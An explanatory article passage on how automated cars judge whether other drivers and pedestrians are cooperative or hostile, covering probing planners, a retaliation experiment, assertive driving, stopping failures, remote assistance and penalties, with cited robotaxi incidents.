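The second step assumes that the two observations are independent, meaning that for a given kind of driver, the first failure to slow does not make the second more likely. This is often false, because driving software may check ten times a second, and a driver who is not slowing now will almost certainly not be slowing a tenth of a second later. If the car treated ten such checks as independent, its belief would fall from 0.9 to about 3 in a million within one second, although the ten checks provide little more evidence than one. Developers can reduce this error by treating a longer stretch of driving as one observation.

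The probabilities also depend on what the automated car does. If it hesitates, a cooperative driver may think it is waiting for her and keep going, which is miscoordination. Suppose this raises her probability of not slowing from 0.2 to 0.7. After observing once that she doesn't slow, the car should then calculate a 0.875 probability that she is cooperative. If it still calculates 0.67, it has failed to account for the effect of its own hesitation.

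A vehicle can also interpret a situation correctly but discard that interpretation too soon. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* relays Waymo's account of a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. The robotaxi stopped as instructed, but passing traffic briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the robotaxi rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Losing sight of the officer was not evidence that the instruction had ended. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo has since updated the software.

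Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, combine a driver's habits with what she is doing now. A classifier labels the driver behind the gap as aggressive, normal or conservative from the average, maximum and variation of her speed and acceleration. The system uses this label to calculate one cooperation score, and calculates another from the distance and relative speed between the two cars. It then combines them:

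cooperation = α × habit score + (1 − α) × interaction score

A neural network sets α to a value between 0 and 1 depending on the situation, so a driver with an aggressive style can still get a high score if she is opening a gap.

On recorded motorway traffic, the system distinguished lane changes from lane keeping with 97 per cent accuracy. Always answering "lane keeping" would have been right for 69 per cent of the samples in the dataset. The accuracy figure covers only what the merging driver did, and the recordings contain no direct measure of whether the driver behind was willing to help. A distracted driver who holds a steady speed might be classed as conservative.

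### Why inattention and hostility look alike

The calculation above treats everyone who does not cooperate as one group. Suppose 8 per cent of drivers are inattentive, 2 per cent are hostile, and both kinds fail to slow with probability 0.9.

| | Cooperative | Inattentive | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| After one failure to slow | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| After two failures to slow | 31% | 55% | 14% |

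The probability of hostility has risen sevenfold, but inattention is still four times as likely as hostility, as it was at the start. Further failures to slow would not change that ratio, because hostile and inattentive drivers fail to slow equally often.

To tell a hostile driver from an inattentive one, the car needs to do something to which they would respond differently. For example, it could give up the merge and drop back. Most drivers would carry on, while someone who wants to harm the passengers might brake to stay alongside. If a hostile driver brakes with probability 0.5 and other drivers with probability 0.02, seeing the driver brake once raises the probability of hostility from 14 to 80 per cent. The test is fairly safe, since dropping back gives an inattentive driver more room.

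The car does not need the distinction in order to merge safely, since the non-cooperative rule in eRSS-RAMP covers both cases.

### Moving to find out

Human drivers often edge towards a gap to see whether somebody will let them in. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, built a planner that does something similar, which they call active probing. "Ego" is the researchers' term for the vehicle making the plan. The planner works in five steps:

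1. It generates many candidate plans by making random changes to its previous one.
2. For each group of similar plans, a learned model predicts several ways in which nearby drivers might respond. It predicts one short step at a time, taking account of where the plan would have put the vehicle by then.
3. It estimates the probability of a collision, giving likelier responses more weight.
4. It gives each plan a cost S, which rises if the vehicle leaves its route, drives at the wrong speed or risks a collision.
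5. It averages the plans, carries out the first moment of the result and starts again.

In the average, plan i has a weight proportional to

exp(−(Sᵢ − lowest S) / β)

so cheaper plans count for more. A smaller β makes the planner favour them more strongly.

The cost function does not directly reward learning about the other driver. Mustafa and colleagues argue that probing emerges because a plan that draws a clear response leaves fewer possible futures to guard against, which lowers the plan's estimated risk. In the Bayesian illustration, a cooperative driver fails to slow with probability 0.7 when the car hesitates and 0.2 when it makes its aim clear, while a non-cooperative driver fails to slow with probability 0.9 in both cases. The driver's response is therefore much more informative when the car makes its aim clear.

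The team tested the planner in the nuPlan simulator, with other drivers ranging from cooperative to non-cooperative. In a merge beside a cooperative driver, the predicted probability that the driver would yield rose as the autonomous vehicle moved across, and the planner went ahead with the merge. Beside a non-cooperative driver, the model quickly came to predict that the driver would carry on, which raised the estimated collision risk, so the planner chose a safer manoeuvre.

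The table compares it with four planners that used the same prediction model but lacked some part of the method.

| How the planner predicts other drivers | Merges completed, next lane | Collisions, slip road | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active probing | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Ignores the effect of its own plan | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Considers responses only to its previous plan | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
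| Considers one response to each plan | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Considers several responses, with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

The slip-road results show why a planner should allow for the possibility that another driver will refuse to yield. When an approaching driver would not make room, the probing planner waited for a safe gap. Two of the other planners overestimated the chance that he would yield, and their vehicles collided with his.

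Mustafa and colleagues report only 20 runs of each situation. A planner with a true collision rate of 10 per cent would have about a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without a collision. The reported merge rates are also inconsistent with 20 runs, because they are not multiples of 5 per cent, though they would be consistent with 16 runs.

The probing vehicle also averaged only about 2.5 to 3.4 metres per second, roughly jogging pace, so the results provide little evidence about motorway speeds. The simulated drivers could not take offence or learn from earlier encounters, but a real driver who learns that the vehicle backs off after a refusal has a reason to refuse every time.

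### When a probe starts the conflict

A probe can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. A driver who was about to leave a gap may see the automated car edging over, think it is pushing in and speed up. The car then records a refusal that it provoked. If its developers use such records to estimate how many drivers are uncooperative, they may make the next version more assertive, which could provoke more refusals.

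Pedestrians may not understand a probe. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality to show 26 people an automated car that slowed, sped up and then stopped for them. They designed this uneven movement to convey the car's uncertainty about the pedestrian. Seven participants interpreted it as uncertainty or hesitation. Others thought the car had a system error, was confused or had changed its mind.

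In Luo and colleagues' study, participants felt safer when the car braked steadily and showed its confidence as a percentage on a screen, though four mistook the percentage for the battery level. The study did not test probing, and the car always stopped. But the results suggest that a car could easily frighten or confuse a pedestrian by speeding up to learn about her.

Probing is easier to justify between slow vehicles than towards pedestrians, because the automated car may have mistaken a confused person for a hostile one. If a confused driver ignores a small drift within the automated car's own lane, there is no danger and the car can move back. A confused pedestrian cannot safely ignore a car moving towards her because she does not know that it will stop, and she may jump back into another lane.

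### How often a hostile label would be wrong

Even good software would often wrongly label people as hostile, because few of the people who get in a vehicle's way are. Suppose one in 1,000 is hostile, and the software flags 95 per cent of hostile people and 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 95 who were hostile and 4,995 who were not. About 98 per cent of the people it flagged would not be hostile.

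The vehicle would identify hostile people more accurately if it waited before judging them. If it judged only people who still blocked it after it had twice tried to leave, perhaps one in ten would be hostile, and the same software would then be wrong about roughly a third of the people it flagged. The people it wrongly flagged might be lost, drunk or ill, or might not understand what the car was trying to do. A developer choosing a response to hostility should consider how it would affect them.

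### Stopping and staying stopped

Stopping does well by that standard. A confused pedestrian gets time to work out what is happening and walk away. But the passengers and the traffic behind have to wait, and someone trying to exploit the car or trap its passengers succeeds.

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) survey incidents in which a stop or another fallback caused trouble. The minimal risk condition is usually a stop, on the reasoning that less movement means less risk. Tandon and colleagues object that this reasoning assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

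An automated vehicle that stops in the road can cause harm without hitting anyone. In March 2026, one stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) describes a similar problem on 4 July 2026, when Waymo's cars blocked junctions as crowds left a fireworks show in San Francisco, leaving some people stuck behind them for more than three hours.

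Staying still can also injure someone directly. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, that stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out and stayed there until emergency services lifted one side of the car.

The survey does not show that stopping is worse than the alternatives. It lists 11 incidents, five of them from one legislative hearing, and one involves a delivery robot instead of a car. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, and nobody has counted the stops that prevented a crash. They also describe one case inconsistently. In the text, they blame a sudden stop for pinning a pedestrian under a tyre, but in their list of incidents they say the vehicle dragged her, so it must have been moving.

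The main proposal is to make vehicles better at understanding people, particularly people with authority. In controlled conditions, one cited system recognised a traffic controller's gestures nearly 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. Under this proposal, the software would estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person making it has authority. A vehicle might be almost certain that a man is signalling it to stop but much less certain that he is a police officer.

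When somebody keeps blocking the vehicle, the best response after stopping may be to leave by another route. If the space behind is clear, the vehicle could reverse slowly and turn round. This frees the passengers without the vehicle having to judge the person's motive, and it does no harm if the person is confused. But it would not have helped where the attacker stayed close to the car, and reversing has its own risks.

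### An automated car that retaliates

A vehicle that always yields gives drivers no reason to stop taking advantage of it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tests whether the threat of retaliation would deter them. The idea comes from repeated games, in which a player may cooperate now because the other player could otherwise retaliate in the next round.

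Retaliation has to be safe, so the car cannot threaten to crash. It should also cost the car as little as possible. Cooper and colleagues express this as choosing a policy π so as to

maximise V_car(π, M(π)), subject to V_human(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

- M(π) is the human driver's best reply to the car's policy.
- V_car and V_human are the average rewards that the car and the human would receive.
- θ is the most that the human may earn in a round of punishment.

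The car chooses the policy that is best for itself among those that keep the human's reward at or below θ. Without this limit, the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a policy and the other chooses its best response, so the researchers call the limited version a Stackelberg punishment.

They applied it to an online game in which two cars meet at a one-lane bridge. The car that starts closer has the right of way. The human player earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds it took to cross. To calculate the car's policy, the researchers used a simplified version in which each car had only four possible positions. The result depended on θ:

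| Limit on the human's reward | What the automated car does |
|---|---|
| 12 cents or more | It lets the human cross first. |
| From 10 to just under 12 cents | It always takes the bridge first and crosses quickly. |
| Less than 10 cents | It takes the bridge first and crosses slowly, blocking the human. |

The policy can also choose between these pure strategies at random. Cooper and colleagues set θ to 2 cents, which made the car block the human for 18 seconds. The harshest possible punishment would have been to block the bridge indefinitely.

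The car normally followed the right of way and backed off to avoid a collision. If the human forced the car off the bridge when the car had priority and then finished first, or blocked the car until time ran out, the software counted this as bullying. The car used the punishment policy in the next round and returned to normal if the human behaved properly in that round. It sounded its horn while the human was bullying it and throughout any punishment round.

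The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person played 20 rounds. The 18 people in the control group faced a car that never retaliated, and the other 37 faced the adaptive one. Both cars behaved the same way until someone bullied them, so the analysis included only people who bullied the car at least once.

| | Control group | Adaptive group |
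|---|---|---|
| Bullied once and then stopped | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

The adaptive policy stopped 45 per cent of bullies after one offence, while everyone in the control group who bullied the car once did so again. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016). Most people in the adaptive group stopped bullying the car after a few rounds of punishment. One participant described barging through for extra money but losing it in the next round, when the car went "agonizingly slow".

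The control group also provides some of the clearest experimental evidence of exploitation. Its members, who were paid to be quick, discovered that the car would back off. Afterwards, only 32 per cent of them described their own driving as fair, compared with 73 per cent of the adaptive group.

### From the bridge to the street

The experiment does not show which part of the policy worked, because no group heard the horn without also facing the delay. The horn may have embarrassed people or explained what they had done wrong. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and add that, without the horn, people had not understood why the car was reacting.

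A bigger difficulty is that each player in the game met the same car 20 times, while a driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi in a city may not meet that car again for months. To retaliate, the fleet would have to share a record of the offence and recognise the driver, perhaps from the number plate, or a pedestrian by their face.

In the simplified game, a human earned about 12 cents for crossing first and 10 cents for waiting, so bullying gained 2 cents. Punishment then reduced the next round's reward from at least 10 cents to 2, a loss of at least 8. If q is the probability that an offender faces punishment, a loss of 8 cents deters a calculating driver only when

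q × 8 > 2

which means that q must be above one in four. In the experiment, punishment was certain unless the offence came in the last round. If q were one in 100 on the street, the loss would have to exceed $2. At the game's rate of one cent for every two seconds, that is a delay of nearly seven minutes.

Delaying the offender in this way would also delay the robotaxi's passengers and everyone queuing behind. The offender might get out and confront the passengers, which nobody could do in the game. Deliberately blocking a road may also be unlawful.

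Retaliation also punishes people who are merely confused. The software classified drivers by their actions, regardless of their reasons, so it would count a driver who had misread which car was closer to the bridge as a bully. On the street, a robotaxi might drive slowly and honk at him a week after a mistake he had not noticed. He would learn nothing from this and might reasonably conclude that the robotaxi was the aggressor. The experiment is therefore better evidence that predictable yielding invites exploitation than that robotaxis should retaliate.

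### Driving more assertively

A company can make its cars less rewarding to exploit, without punishing anyone, by having them take their turn when they are entitled to it. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", as Bindley reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He said passive cars disrupt traffic and Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. For example, its cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

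Assertive driving could reduce miscoordination as well as exploitation. If a car moves off promptly at a four-way stop, other drivers can more easily tell that it is taking its turn. But Bindley gives no figures on whether people now take advantage of the cars less often. She also describes some undesirable behaviour, including an illegal U-turn in front of police. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front.

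WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable. That may be true for drivers who expect a car to take its turn, but a pedestrian still in front of the car could reasonably see the same movement as a threat.

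Assertiveness is especially risky when the person in the way has authority. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, one reason was that a car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car does this by zigzagging across the lanes with its lights on. A vehicle with a simple rule for getting past obstructive drivers would try to overtake the patrol car.

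If the person obstructing the car is merely confused, the harm depends on how the car asserts itself. When the car takes its turn at a junction, a hesitant driver loses only a few seconds, provided the car can still stop if he pulls out. If the car passes close to a confused pedestrian, or accelerates before she is clear, it may be unable to avoid her if she makes another mistake. A developer could therefore let the car be more assertive towards drivers than towards pedestrians.

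### Pedestrians whom the car does not let cross

Pedestrians have complained that robotaxis do not yield when they should. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week that did not stop as he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. He would step onto the crossing, look at the car and wait to see whether it stopped. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. He replied that this prediction should not override a law meant to protect him.

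In these encounters, the car was the non-cooperative road user, since Fowler was where drivers were legally expected to stop. His caution may also have confirmed the software's prediction. If the software predicts that a pedestrian will wait and the car keeps going, he has to wait. The recording then shows a person who did not cross, and a model trained on it may become more likely to predict that people like him do not intend to cross. To avoid this, developers would have to label such recordings by who had priority as well as what happened next.

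One man's observations at one crossing cannot show how common the problem is, but others have reported similar encounters. The Frisc's *Cruise robotaxis were banned from SF streets* describes a video in which a car from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, accelerates towards two women and two children on a crossing, brakes briefly and swerves round them. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) reports that a CNN investigation also found close calls between Waymos and pedestrians or cyclists.

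Waymo's crash record is more favourable. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports Waymo's own estimate that, up to the end of 2025, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. This is compatible with Fowler's experience, because a car can reliably avoid hitting people and still make them give up their priority, and injury statistics do not include pedestrians who step back.

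### Asking a person for help

When the software cannot tell what somebody wants, it can request remote assistance. A remote assistant only gives advice, whereas a teleoperator drives the vehicle remotely. Tandon and colleagues note that teleoperation needs a fast, reliable connection because any lag delays the operator's reaction.

A remote human assistant might recognise that a person in front of the car is lost rather than hostile, but can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US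 agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car's first response was safer than the one it adopted after consulting a human assistant. A yes-or-no question may also have left out information that would have helped the assistant, such as the software's confidence that the signals were on. For obstructive pedestrians, a developer could let an assistant's answer make the car more cautious immediately but require further checks before an answer makes it less cautious. The car would then not move towards a pedestrian just because an assistant mistakenly said she was blocking it on purpose.

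Remote assistance can also run short when many cars need it at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stalled at junctions without working traffic lights while they waited for confirmation from remote staff, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). If a company has 70 assistants and each request takes two minutes, they can handle 35 requests a minute. If 700 cars ask at once, the last will wait about 20 minutes. A crowd that deliberately blocked many cars could cause a similar queue.

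California now requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also order driverless vehicles to clear an area within two minutes. These rules help a firefighter whose way is blocked, but they are less help to a passenger whose car cannot move because someone is standing against it.

### Penalties for people and for companies

The law could also punish people who interfere with the cars, which already record most of the interference on camera. The opinion article *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, from Changing Lanes, considers automatically fining people identified by number plate or facial recognition. Its author doubts that Western cities would accept the surveillance, and points out that several US states and cities have recently decriminalised jaywalking.

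Fines have an advantage over anything the car does in the moment because a person can review the recording before issuing one, and someone who was confused or ill can explain and appeal. Automatically fining everyone the software labelled as hostile, and leaving them to object, would remove much of this protection. Fines also do not depend on the offender meeting the same robotaxi again, but they come too late to help a trapped passenger and may not deter someone who is drunk or in a rage.

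The article recommends social pressure, such as a loud alarm or a remote worker telling the person over a loudspeaker to step away. It rejects physical deterrents such as water guns because they would eventually hit an innocent person. But an alarm could also panic someone with dementia who has wandered into the road, and draw a hostile crowd around her. A calm spoken question would do less harm, and her answer might show that she needs help. No experiment has yet compared these responses on confused people.

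Penalties can also apply to the companies. When Fowler complained in 2024, California could not meaningfully ticket a driverless car. Since 1 July 2026, the state has been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance when its car commits a moving violation, including failing to yield to a pedestrian. The company must report the details within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in more serious cases. Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations lets the regulator act on patterns.

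These notices may conflict with Waymo's reasons for making its cars more assertive. A company can now receive a notice if its car passes a waiting pedestrian, but waiting too long for somebody who never meant to cross usually only delays the car. The safest way for a company to avoid notices is to have its cars yield whenever there is doubt, which would also benefit people who exploit the cars' caution.
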